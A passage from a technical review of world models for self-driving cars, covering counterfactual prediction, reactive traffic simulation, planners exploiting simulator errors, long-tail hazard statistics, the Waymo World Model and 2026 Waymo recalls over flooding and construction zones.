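The Wisconsin researchers tested that use on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort. They picked 200 scenes in which one driving policy's path scored above 0.9 and another's scored below 0.2. A world model generated a video for each path, and a fixed formula chose between them.

Always choosing the better path would have given an average score of 0.959. Choosing based on Vista's videos gave 0.637, and choosing based on the retrained model's videos gave 0.783. Because the bad paths all scored below 0.2, these averages imply that Vista led to the right choice in roughly 58% to 66% of scenes and the retrained model in 77% to 82%. Choosing at random would be right half the time. The retrained model still led to the wrong choice in about one scene in five, and the researchers had selected scenes in which the wrong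 path scored much lower than the right one.

They also drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart, which someone pulled across the road. In three of the six trials, the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. The researchers chose ten moments from each trial, five before the dummy started to cross and five while the human driver was braking for it. At each moment, the models had to choose between continuing and braking, and the driver's action counted as correct.

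Before the dummy started crossing, Vista was right at all 30 moments and the retrained model at 27, braking slightly too early in the other three. During the crossing, the retrained model was right at all 30 moments and Vista at only 9. In one example, the retrained model scored continuing at 0.06 and braking at 0.98, while Vista scored them at 0.75 and 0.59. In Vista's video, the dummy stayed at about the same distance although the van kept moving.

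This test is valuable because the model had never trained on footage from the van, and the candidate paths did not come from crash recordings, so they couldn't reveal an impact. However, moments from the same trial resemble each other, so the evidence is closer to six cases than to sixty. The van was also moving at only about 2 to 4 metres per second before the driver braked. The models never controlled the van, and could not have done so in real time, because the retrained model needs about 23 seconds to generate one clip.

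### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

Choosing a path before acting and investigating an incident afterwards are different tasks, even if both seem to ask what would happen if the car braked. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question, which for driving are:

- Prediction: given what the sensors have shown, and perhaps what the driver did, what usually comes next?
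- Intervention: what would happen if we made the car brake, whatever the driver would have chosen?
- Counterfactual: in this recorded episode, where the car did not brake, what would have happened if it had?

A model that accurately predicts what happens in driving logs can still be wrong about the effects of a different action, because drivers act on clues that the model may not receive. Suppose human drivers usually pull out in front of another car only after its driver has waved them on, and the wave is too small to see in the video. In the logs, the other car gives way 98% of the time. If a policy pulls out without waiting for a wave, only 60% of drivers might give way. A model that had learned the logs perfectly would still predict 98%, and more logs of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

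In August 2026, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, showed that a counterfactual needs something more. They object to a common practice in which developers give a model the start of a recording and a different action, then call the output a counterfactual. In their notation, H is the history before the action changes, a′ is the alternative action, Y is the video that follows, and F⁺ is the rest of the recording. The usual procedure samples from

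p(Y | H, a′)

but the counterfactual is

p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺)

where Y_a′ is the video that would have followed under a′.

The main example is a car that emerges from a side street. The history H shows the ego vehicle approaching the junction, but the other car appears only later in the recording. A prediction of what would have happened had the ego vehicle accelerated should still include that car, but a model that receives only H and the alternative action a′ has no information about it.

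Writing w for the full state of the world, including what the camera can't see yet, makes the difference explicit:

p(Y | H, a′) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) · p(w | H) dw

p(Y_a′ | H, F⁺) = ∫ p(Y | w, a′) · p(w | H, F⁺) dw

Both formulas average over possible worlds and use the same rule for how each world develops, but they weight the worlds differently. Suppose a car emerges within a second at 5% of junctions that look like this one. A perfect model of p(Y | H, a′) would generate the car in 5% of its rollouts, which is correct for that distribution. But the car did emerge in the recorded episode, so nearly every counterfactual rollout should contain it. Training on a million more hours of driving could make the 5% estimate more accurate, but would not move it towards 100%.

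Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps. We infer the state of the world from the whole recording (abduction), replace the action, and predict forward from that state. Developers who use only the history before the action leave out abduction.

### The same second, run three times

A real recording never shows what would have happened under another action, so Zhang and colleagues used the CARLA simulator, which can repeat the same scene exactly. They built 186 cases in which a vehicle emerges from a side street, cuts in or brakes ahead, and ran each one three times:

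1. In the first run, the ego vehicle follows its original path and the event happens. This serves as the recording.
2. In the second, the ego vehicle accelerates, slows or stops, and everything else repeats. This is the correct counterfactual, P.
3. In the third, the ego vehicle moves as in the second run but the event never happens. This is the reference without the event, U.

The models see 1.5 seconds of history and have to generate the next second. To score a video V, the researchers compare its image features with both references:

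D(V) = s(V, P) − s(V, U)

recovered fraction = (D(V) − D(U)) / (D(P) − D(U))

where s measures similarity. A score of 0 means that the video matches the run without the event, 1 means that it matches the correct counterfactual, and 0.5 means that it is equally similar to both.

Given only the history and the new action, Vista scored 0.38 and another open model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.31. On the side-street cases, where the event appears only after the history ends, they scored 0.29 and 0.25. Their videos were therefore closer to the world in which the car never emerged than to the one in which it did.

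The researchers then supplied the missing evidence without retraining either model. Their program estimates the distance of every pixel in the rest of the recording, turns the frames into coloured 3D points, and renders those points from where the camera would have been under the new action. The world model fills in whatever the recording did not show. This raised the scores to 0.70 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld, and to about 0.75 on the side-street cases. Perceptual error against the correct video fell from 0.423 to 0.169 for Vista and from 0.291 to 0.211 for DrivingWorld.

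Most of the gain came from moving the recorded pixels. When the program pasted them into the model's original video without the final filling-in and blending, the scores were already 0.68 and 0.67. Those final steps mainly made the picture cleaner. The experiment shows that the recording contains the missing information, but not that either world model can reason from it.

A control test also shows that the score does not reliably detect a wrong scene. Pixels from half a second earlier scored only about 0.4, as expected, but pixels from a different case with a similar event scored 0.62 and 0.64, nearly as high as pixels from the correct episode in the same test. Only the perceptual error, which rose to about 0.56 for both models, showed that the scene was wrong.

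Both models were also trained on real footage rather than CARLA's computer graphics, so their low starting scores may partly reflect unfamiliar images. The argument from the formulas doesn't depend on that. A more serious limitation is that the other vehicles follow a script and never react. Zhang and colleagues justify this by testing only one second, which leaves other drivers little time to respond. Over a longer period, moving recorded pixels would preserve behaviour that should have changed. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down would keep walking.

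### How other road users react

Driving logs don't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different action. One way to test a simulator is therefore to make the ego vehicle depart from the recording and check whether the surrounding traffic responds appropriately. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to models that generate traffic movements without images.

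They collected 2,636 scenarios in which the ego vehicle turns another way, moves sideways or changes speed, and checked by hand that the other road users could reasonably avoid a collision. When everyone else repeated their recorded movements, an average of 0.98 road users per scenario hit the ego vehicle and were at fault. The table shows the same count for five learned models, and how closely each model matched the recordings in the conventional test, where the model also controls the ego vehicle.

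| Traffic model | Path error in the conventional test (ADE) | Collisions in the conventional test | Collisions when the ego vehicle departs from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |

All five models reacted to some extent, since they caused far fewer collisions than replaying the log did. But for the three most accurate models, collisions were 11 to 15 times as frequent when the ego vehicle departed from the log. Part of the increase arises because the conventional test is too easy. In that test the model controls every vehicle, so it can use the ego vehicle's planned path to keep the others out of its way.

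How closely a model matched the log was also a poor predictor of how well it reacted. MTR's path error was three times TrajTok's and it had more near misses, but the two caused almost the same number of collisions. Updating the models' plans more often, which requires neither more data nor a larger model, generally helped because they could respond sooner to what the ego vehicle was doing.

Before ReactDrive generates a video, one component estimates where nearby road users will go in response to the ego vehicle's planned path. Wang and colleagues compared these estimates with recorded positions during training, which directly corrected the model's predictions of movement as well as pixels. On recorded episodes from one dataset, the error in other road users' paths was 1.03 with the component and 1.14 without it. FID, a measure of image quality, was slightly better without the component,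 so a developer who looked only at image quality would have chosen the version that predicted paths less accurately.

No recording shows how drivers would have reacted to an action nobody took, so people judged the models' predicted reactions instead. Participants preferred ReactDrive's reactions in 598 of 623 comparisons with five other models. This is strong evidence that its reactions look more plausible, but people can't know what a particular driver would have done.

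The same study counts fewer simulated collisions as better, and ReactDrive had the fewest. That result is ambiguous because a faithful simulator should sometimes show a crash when a car moves into an occupied lane. A model with survivorship bias would score well because it leaves out crashes that should happen. Distinguishing caution from this bias requires a test that includes both real crashes and safe encounters.

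Simulated drivers can also learn to react more like those in the logs. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Making the World React Realistically*, trained them in closed loop alongside a driving policy that sees only the generated images. Part of the reward for each reaction is

log (q / p)

where q is how often reactions of that kind occur in the logs and p is how often they occur in the simulation. A driver earns more for a reaction that the simulation produces too rarely. The features that define a reaction are the time to collision when it begins, the strongest acceleration or braking, and the relative speed at the end. The researchers report that their method reduced the difference between simulated and recorded interactions by 85%.

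They also made brake lights and indicators match what each simulated driver was about to do, which affected the ego vehicle's driving in a quarter of the scenarios. But reactions that are realistic on average can still be wrong in a particular encounter. Simulated traffic that closely matches the logs can also have the same survivorship bias as the logs.

### How planners exploit errors

A world model's errors do more damage when a planner searches for the action with the best predicted result. *RENEW* (2026) describes this problem, called model exploitation, in which a policy can find situations that the model gets wrong and collect high simulated rewards it would not get in reality. The risk applies to any policy that learns by trial and error inside a learned simulator, as in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and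 Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, gives the same warning about automated driving.

No intention to cheat is needed, because selection alone produces the effect. Suppose that a planner considers 100 paths, 5 of which would end in a crash, and that its world model detects each crash with 86% probability. A path chosen at random has only a 0.7% chance of being dangerous and looking safe. But the planner chooses the path with the highest score, and a dangerous path that looks safe may score highest because it is faster. If such a path always wins, the planner takes a dangerous one whenever the model misses at least one of the five:

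1 − 0.86⁵ ≈ 53%

With 400 paths, 20 of them dangerous, the figure rises to 95%. A wider search makes the result worse because it includes more dangerous paths that the model could miss. The example assumes misses are independent. If the model tends to miss the same kind of crash, the risk is lower in most scenes but much higher in scenes with that kind of crash.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it rates one policy above another that is better in reality. The paper considers sets of policies that include every small variation of at least one policy, as most learning methods do. It proves that on such a set, any model whose ranking differs from the true ranking is exploitable, unless all the policies are equally good in reality or according to the model.

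By itself, this is less alarming than it sounds, because the two policies might differ by a trivial amount. The paper therefore also asks how far ahead a planner can look before a reversal larger than ε becomes possible. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the model's probabilities for the next step and the real ones. If ε is 1, the largest reward a single step can bring, the formula becomes 1 + 1/√δ. A δ of 0.001 then allows about 33 steps, or 16 seconds at half a second per step. Ten minutes would require a δ below one in a million.

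Because δ is defined as the largest error, a few driving situations can make it large even if the model predicts ordinary traffic almost perfectly. If the model assigns a 9% probability to a collision that is certain to happen in the next step, δ is at least 0.91 and the safe horizon is about two steps. Lowering the average loss helps only if it also reduces the error in those situations.

The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and planners often do much better. The proof also covers only worlds with a finite number of states and actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on a simulated task of swinging a two-part pendulum upright. The differences were small, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step. Short rollouts are also a common safeguard in the survey by Zidan and colleagues. Frequent replanning helps a car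 as well, but only if the model detects the danger while there is still time to brake, and Vista usually failed to detect it half a second before impact.

Another safeguard is to train several models and distrust any plan for which their predictions differ. This works well for errors that vary from one model to the next. It may miss survivorship bias, because models trained on the same logs can all predict the same safe ending.

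### More logs, different data or a different question

More logs of the same kind should improve predictions of ordinary encounters, such as a driver giving way at a merge or slowing behind a bus. The logs contain many of these encounters, and the outcomes vary enough for a model to learn how likely each one is. Waymo's motion models became more accurate with more logs.

Learning to predict collisions requires different data from ordinary driving. If 1 clip in 10,000 led to a crash, collecting the 6,194 crash clips in the Wisconsin training set from ordinary driving would take about 62 million clips, or nearly 70,000 hours at four seconds each. A large fleet could record that much, but crashes would still make up only 0.01% of the examples and would carry almost no weight in training. The researchers instead used existing accident footage, made it a large share of the training set, and trained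 the model for less than eight days on eight GPUs.

This result partly supports *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from Shanghai AI Laboratory. It argues that the diversity of training data limits what a model can do, while architecture and compute only affect how efficiently the model approaches that limit. The article doesn't test this premise, and the Wisconsin study isn't a clean test of it, because the researchers changed the loss along with the data and did not vary the model's size.

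Predicting reactions to unusual driving also requires different data, because careful human drivers rarely do what a half-trained policy does. Useful sources include logs from many different policies, and closed-track tests where the timing of a manoeuvre does not depend on what the other driver has just signalled. Preventing a policy from exploiting the model's errors requires new data throughout training, because the policy may find new errors each time it improves. Developers therefore have to check the model's predictions for the policy's preferred actions against reality, and retrain the model where those predictions are wrong.

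A question about a particular recorded episode needs a different query that includes the rest of the recording. A tester who wants to see a specific crash, and doesn't need the model to predict one, also needs a different query. In 158 scenes, the Wisconsin researchers gave their model boxes that steered another road user into or away from a conflict. The model could draw these encounters because the researchers had already decided what would happen. For each metre of sideways movement the boxes prescribed, vehicles in the video moved the equivalent of about 0.96 m and pedestrians 0.84 m.

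Even with the full recording, an investigator can't know how a particular driver would have reacted to an action the ego vehicle never took. The recording can narrow the possibilities, for instance by showing that the driver was speeding or had already started to brake. But the best available answer is still a range of reactions with probabilities, and a single video from a world model shows only one of those reactions.

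## Rare events and why average error can mislead

Crashes are a known kind of event, so developers can search for footage of them. Cars also meet hazards that nobody has listed, each too rare to affect the average error on recorded driving. Whether more driving will eventually cover these hazards depends on how quickly frequency drops from the more common ones to the rarer ones.

### How fast new kinds of hazard run out

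Number the kinds of hazard from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that the k-th kind makes up a share

pₖ = c·k^(−s)

of all encounters with hazards. Here s is greater than 1, and c is whatever makes the shares add up to 1. After n encounters, the chance that a given kind has never turned up is about e^(−n·pₖ). The chance that the next encounter is with a kind never seen before is therefore

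U(n) = Σ pₖ·e^(−n·pₖ) ≈ B·n^(−(s−1)/s)

where B depends only on s. The exponent follows from a rough count. A kind has probably turned up once its expected number of encounters, n·pₖ, passes 1, which is true of about the first K = (c·n)^(1/s) kinds. The kinds beyond K together make up a share proportional to K^(−(s−1)), and writing K in terms of n gives the formula.

If s is 2, the exponent is −1/2, so halving the unseen share takes 4 times as much driving. If s is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3 and halving takes 8 times as much. In general the factor is 2^(s/(s−1)), which grows without limit as s approaches 1.

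| s | Driving needed to halve the unseen share | Driving needed to cut it to a tenth | Unseen share after a million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 0.07% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 0.9% |
| 1.2 | 64 times | 1,000,000 times | 11% |

Failures on rare events barely change a world model's average error over ordinary footage. Suppose that 1 clip in 1,000 shows a hazard, and that 0.9% of those hazards are of an unseen kind. Even if the model's error on the unseen kinds is ten times its usual error, they raise the average by less than 0.01%. The curve that Besnier and colleagues fitted to their losses was off by about 0.6%, so nobody would notice a change this small.

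The same hazards can matter a great deal for safety. If a driving policy fails in 1 of every 10 encounters with unseen kinds of hazard and 1 of every 1,000 with familiar kinds, the unseen kinds account for nearly half of all failures, even though they make up only 0.9% of encounters.

### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that nothing learned from one hazard carries over to another. Under this assumption, experience with a fallen ladder doesn't help a car handle a fallen wardrobe. Real systems do generalise to some extent. If a system can handle 90% of the kinds of hazard it has never met, the share it can't handle drops to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. With an s of 1.5, achieving the same reduction without generalisation would take 1,000 times more driving. The exponent stays the same, however, unless the system also gets better at generalising as it sees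 more.

The model also makes the optimistic assumption that one encounter is enough to learn a kind. It assumes that encounters are independent, but a storm brings the same hazard to many cars on the same day, so a million real encounters contain less variety than the formula predicts. It also assumes that the power law continues far beyond the kinds anyone has logged. Finally, its results depend on where one kind ends and the next begins. "Flooded road" could be one kind or, if split by depth, speed and current, several dozen.

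The Good–Turing estimate avoids some of these assumptions. It approximates the chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 300 of 100,000 logged hazards are the only examples of their kind, that chance is roughly 0.3%. The method works for any pattern of frequencies, but it still requires independent encounters and an agreed list of kinds.

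### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, made the argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) with two imaginary cars. Each car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and gets a billion miles of testing.

The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and the engineers may be able to fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1% of them. After the engineers fix everything they found, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

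Before the fixes, the two cars have the same failure rate, so a developer can't tell from the average which situation applies, but can tell from how often surprises repeat. Both test programmes would record about 1,000 surprises. In the first, the same 100 kinds would keep recurring, while in the second nearly every surprise would be new.

*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures may never make it acceptably safe. The car would also have to detect when something is unfamiliar and stay safe while it is uncertain.

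More recently, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* put more weight on combinations of ordinary things. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is leaning on a stop sign's pole that is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Such combinations multiply quickly. If a scene has 30 features that can each take ten values, there are about 4 million ways to choose just three features and set their values.

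Koopman also argues that finding an edge case may not be enough, because retraining can fail to correct it. His example is a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end training makes unwanted behavior hard to remove.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, reject part of this picture. They say the problem is that dangerous events are rare and driving involves a huge number of variables, so the little information the data contain about danger is buried under normal driving. In their view, it isn't essential whether these events follow a long-tailed distribution. Koopman's second car illustrates their point, since all its surprises are equally rare and their distribution has no tail.

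Their argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which training moves a network's parameters. A training program estimates it by averaging the contributions of many examples. Let Y be one example's contribution and p the share of examples that are safety-critical. Liu and Feng compare the usual average with one that sets the contribution of every normal example to zero. If normal examples contribute nothing on average, both have the same expected value. If the size of Y also doesn't depend on whether an example is critical, then

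variance of the usual average ≥ 10^r × variance of the filtered average, with r = −log₁₀ p

When one example in a million is critical, r is 6 and the usual average has at least a million times the variance. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity, which is accurate because they define rarity as a logarithm. In terms of p itself, the ratio is 1/p.

Suppose that a fraction p of training examples are critical, and that normal and critical examples produce gradients of the same size, but the normal gradients average to zero. In an average over n examples, the useful signal is then proportional to p and the noise to 1/√n, so the signal exceeds the noise only when n is larger than about 1/p². If the normal examples are filtered out, about 1/p examples before filtering are enough. For an event that occurs in 1 clip out of 10,000, training would need about 100 million clips without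 filtering and 10,000 with it.

The theorem's conditions fit world models less well than the task Liu and Feng had in mind, which was training simulated drivers to provoke dangerous situations. Uneventful driving teaches those drivers almost nothing, but it shows a world model what roads, cars and people look like, information the model also needs to draw a rare scene. Liu and Feng also say that Y is most likely to be independent of danger at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. A model already trained on general video is well past that point. The result explains why rare events are hard to learn from unselected data, but the factor of a million shouldn't be taken as a measurement of any driving model.

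Ordinary rebalancing may fall short. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for imbalanced data usually handle ratios of common to rare examples below 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception often involves ratios above a million to 1. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because they produce fewer of the rare events needed for training.

Collecting crashes alone would not be enough either. An earlier version of the argument, Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), explains that training also needs near misses, so that the network can learn what separates them from crashes. Even in a recording of a crash, the part before the danger begins may hold no useful information.

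They propose making better use of rare-event data, building models that generalise and reason better, and reducing the number of dangerous situations, for instance by using roadside sensors to tell cars what is round a corner.

### Finding rare scenes and making them

Supporters of learned simulators have a strong reply to both arguments, which is that developers don't have to use hazards in the same proportions as they occur on the road.

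Some of the rare scenes are already in the logs and have to be picked out, as Zheng and colleagues did for two types of scene that their policy handled badly. Tesla has proposed shadow mode, in which software compares what the driving system would have done with what the human driver did and flags the disagreements, though Liu and Feng found no details of it in the literature. Selection directly addresses the curse of rarity by raising the share of critical examples. It cannot supply examples of hazards that the fleet has never encountered, so it leaves U(n) unchanged.

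With synthetic scenes, engineers can generate any hazard they can describe a thousand times, at different speeds and in different light, even if no car in the fleet will meet it for a decade. The idea is older than generative video. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, O'Kelly et al. (2018) made dangerous traffic behaviour more frequent in a highway simulation, then corrected the statistics for the change. They could estimate the probability of an accident 2 to 20 times faster than by plain sampling. But their method speeds up only events that the traffic model can already produce, so it can't find a hazard, such as a mattress on the road, that the simulator doesn't include.

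A generative model trained only on a company's own logs has a similar limit. It can combine a cyclist and fog that both appear in the logs, but it has no tornado footage to learn from. General video broadens the training data, so it answers the long-tail argument better than selection or recombination does. That argument assumes no transfer, but as the arithmetic above shows, a moderate amount of transfer can help more than any feasible amount of driving. The evidence for transfer in driving is still thin. The lamp experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues gives some support from a much simpler setting, where only models with general video pretraining kept several lamps distinct.

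General video of floods rarely comes with the water's depth, laser scanner readings, or a record of what a driver did and how the car responded. A model trained on it may therefore learn how a flood looks much better than how it affects a car.

Koopman expects generated training data to help with some unusual combinations but not to be sufficient, because the generator is itself statistical. There are therefore kinds of events that the generator has not seen either. In 2018, Koopman raised the same objection to simulation in general: "Only tests things you have thought of!"

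### The Waymo World Model

The most prominent attempt to use general video in this way is the Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced on 6 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). It is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive video at 720p and 24 frames per second. The abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Genie 3* describes the model as staying consistent for minutes. Users can change the generated world with a text prompt while the model runs.

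At the time of the announcement, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver. A hazard that occurs on average once in a billion miles would have had an 82% chance of not appearing in that distance. According to Waymo, most simulators in the industry are trained only on the developer's own driving data, so they have no examples of hazards that the developer's cars haven't encountered.

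Genie 3 produces only flat video, so Waymo trained the model further to generate matching lidar for its own sensors. Engineers control the simulation in several ways:

- Driving actions determine how the ego vehicle moves, so they can replay a recorded drive along a different route.
- The scene layout sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- Text changes the weather or time of day, or creates a whole scene.

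The model can also convert ordinary dashcam or phone footage into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded at that spot. Waymo says this gives the most realistic results, because the simulation starts from a real event. A more efficient version of the model runs longer scenes, such as a car squeezing past an obstruction in a narrow street.

Waymo's announcement supports these claims with demonstrations, including a tornado, a lion, a car-sized tumbleweed and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. It doesn't report how often a generated scene goes wrong, how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, or whether Waymo's driving software behaves the same way in a simulated scene as in the real one. Because the clips are selected successes, they show only that the model can produce such scenes.

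Some of the missing tests would be easy for Waymo to run. Its cars record camera images and lidar together, so it could generate lidar from the images alone and compare the result with the recorded lidar. No such comparison exists for a tornado. A developer could still test the model on moderately rare events, such as hail or a burst water main, that the fleet has recorded but that were not in the training data. If the model's accuracy fell steadily as events became rarer, that would be a reason to doubt its tornado simulations.

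### Flooded roads and construction zones

In spring 2026, two problems with Waymo's cars led to recalls. The recall documents come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, but Waymo wrote their accounts of events.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), dated 6 May, describes how a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove on. The flood swept it into Salado Creek in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo had become stranded in flood water in the same city earlier that month, about two months after service began there.

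The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles running the software. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars from operating when and where there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The final remedy was still in development as of the May filing, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing it.

The second recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026, amended 2 July), covers 3,871 vehicles and concerns construction zones on freeways. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

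Waymo started updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help.

Both problems came back in some form. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The DMV noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action over the May incidents. A week later, central San Francisco had its wettest 18 November since 1918, and the mayor counted at least five Waymos stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó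 robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The press reports don't establish whether those cars misjudged the water or stopped to avoid crossing it. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) adds that a Waymo had already driven into a flooded street in Atlanta after the May recall.

### What the recalls show

The flood recall is clear evidence of a fault in the driving system. The car detected the water but then made a bad decision, perhaps because it underestimated the depth or because its software treated slowing down as a sufficient response. Training on more pictures of floods would not necessarily have fixed this. The construction recall involved both failures of recognition and wrong priorities, and Waymo's wording doesn't make clear how much each contributed.

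Neither problem fits the long-tail model very well, because roadworks are common and flooding is a familiar hazard in Texas. An earlier recall involved an even more ordinary situation. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some cars stopped for a school bus and then drove off while the bus's lights were still flashing. Koopman would count all of these as edge cases, because he defines an edge case as something the training data lack and holds that any mistake not caused by an equipment fault reveals one. This definition helps engineers because it stops companies from excusing failures as bad luck. But it makes the claim that edge cases cause the mistakes true by definition, so the recalls can't be evidence for it.

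The events also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. All the cars run much the same software, so one fault can show up across the fleet as soon as conditions trigger it. The thirteen events are therefore closer to two or three independent encounters than to thirteen.

It is tempting to conclude that the world model failed as well, since Waymo had shown off a simulated flood two months before a real one carried away its car. The evidence doesn't support that. Neither recall report mentions simulation, and the recalled software goes back to March 2022, long before Waymo announced the model. Several explanations fit the facts:

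- Waymo may never have simulated deep water on a fast road. A cul-de-sac full of still water is a different test.
- The world model may have generated such a scene incorrectly, for example with laser reflections unlike those from real flood water.
- The simulation may have been accurate, and the simulated car may have driven into the water too, but the test may not have counted that as a failure.
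- Waymo may have known about the behaviour and judged the risk to be acceptable until it had a fix.

Only the second is a fault in the world model. Waymo could test for it by rebuilding the 20 April incident in the simulator and running the software the car had at the time. If the simulated car slowed down and drove on, the simulator would have reproduced the fault, and the problem would be the choice of tests or the decision to release the software. If the simulated car stopped, the generated sensor data would be the first thing to check.

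Even a convincing picture of the flood would leave out the reason it is dangerous. A car floats when the water it displaces weighs as much as it does. For a car of 2,200 kg with a watertight underside of 8 square metres, that takes about

2,200 / (1,000 × 8) ≈ 0.28 m

of water above the underside, and a current can push the car aside before then. From the driver's seat, 10 cm and 30 cm of muddy water can look the same. A video model that lets the car drive through both would have made a serious error in an image with nothing visibly wrong.

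### Rare, unimagined and new

The flood was rare for any one car, but Waymo had clearly thought of floods. A rare hazard that engineers already know about is the easiest case for a world model, because they can use the model to generate it, vary it and add it to the training data in any proportion. The generated version may be inaccurate, but a few real recordings may be enough to check it. Operators can also keep their cars away from such hazards while they work on a fix, as Waymo did with its weather rules.

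Hazards that nobody has thought of are a different problem, because nobody can write a prompt for them. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and might have driven between them. He slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. Each part of that scene is ordinary, but an engineer probably wouldn't have thought to simulate the combination.

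Repeatedly fixing whatever fails in a fixed set of simulations doesn't prepare a car for rare events outside that set. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the pesticide paradox, after an older idea in software testing. A system that passes all its tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. A generative model could help by randomly producing scenes that nobody specified, including odd combinations. But most of these scenes would be ordinary, and someone would still have to decide what the car should have done in the strange ones. Another approach is for the car to recognise unfamiliar situations and become cautious or ask a remote assistant for help, which doesn't require anyone to predict those situations. Koopman regards this as essential but far from solved, because learned systems tend to be overconfident when a situation is unfamiliar.

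Some hazards did not exist when the developer collected the data. A new kind of vehicle may appear, or a city may change how it marks roadworks. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) lists continual change in the environment and every update to the car's software among the reasons that past experience may no longer count. Moving into a new city has much the same effect, since the mix of hazards there differs from the one the car learned.

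The long-tail formula assumes a fixed set of hazards, so it can't represent the arrival of new kinds. Suppose a million encounters have reduced the unseen share to 0.07%, and new kinds of hazard then come to make up 0.5% of encounters. The unseen share rises to about 0.57%, eight times what it was, and no amount of older footage would have prevented the rise. Recent footage helps quickly if there is a single common new hazard, because it would turn up after about 200 encounters. If there are thousands of rare new hazards instead, the unseen share again falls slowly as footage accumulates.

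## Using a world model to test a driving system

Before releasing new driving software, a developer can run it in a world model and count what goes wrong. This is quick and endangers nobody, but it is hard to work out what a good result means for driving on real roads.

### From generated frames to a failure count

A test uses the closed loop described earlier, in which the policy plans a path, the simulated car moves, and the world model generates the next camera images. The tester starts each run with real footage from just before the event of interest. The run ends when the car crashes, leaves the road or reaches the end of the test, and a scorer decides whether the run failed. The tester repeats this over many scenes, and the share of failed runs is the simulated failure rate.

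That rate depends partly on the scorer. In the simulator that Xiaomi's team uses for training, the scorer records a collision when the outline of the ego vehicle overlaps that of another object on a map of the scene. It doesn't use the images. If the world model fails to draw a parked van that is still on the map, the policy may drive into the van because it is missing from the images, and the scorer counts the collision against the policy. A scorer that used only the video would record no collision. Neither result shows what the policy would have done if the van had been visible.

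Open-loop tests need fewer resources, but *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* found that their scores correlate even less with closed-loop driving than earlier studies had reported. According to *LaWanle* (2026), the planners UniAD and VAD collided in 89% and 93% of simulated runs involving a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle.

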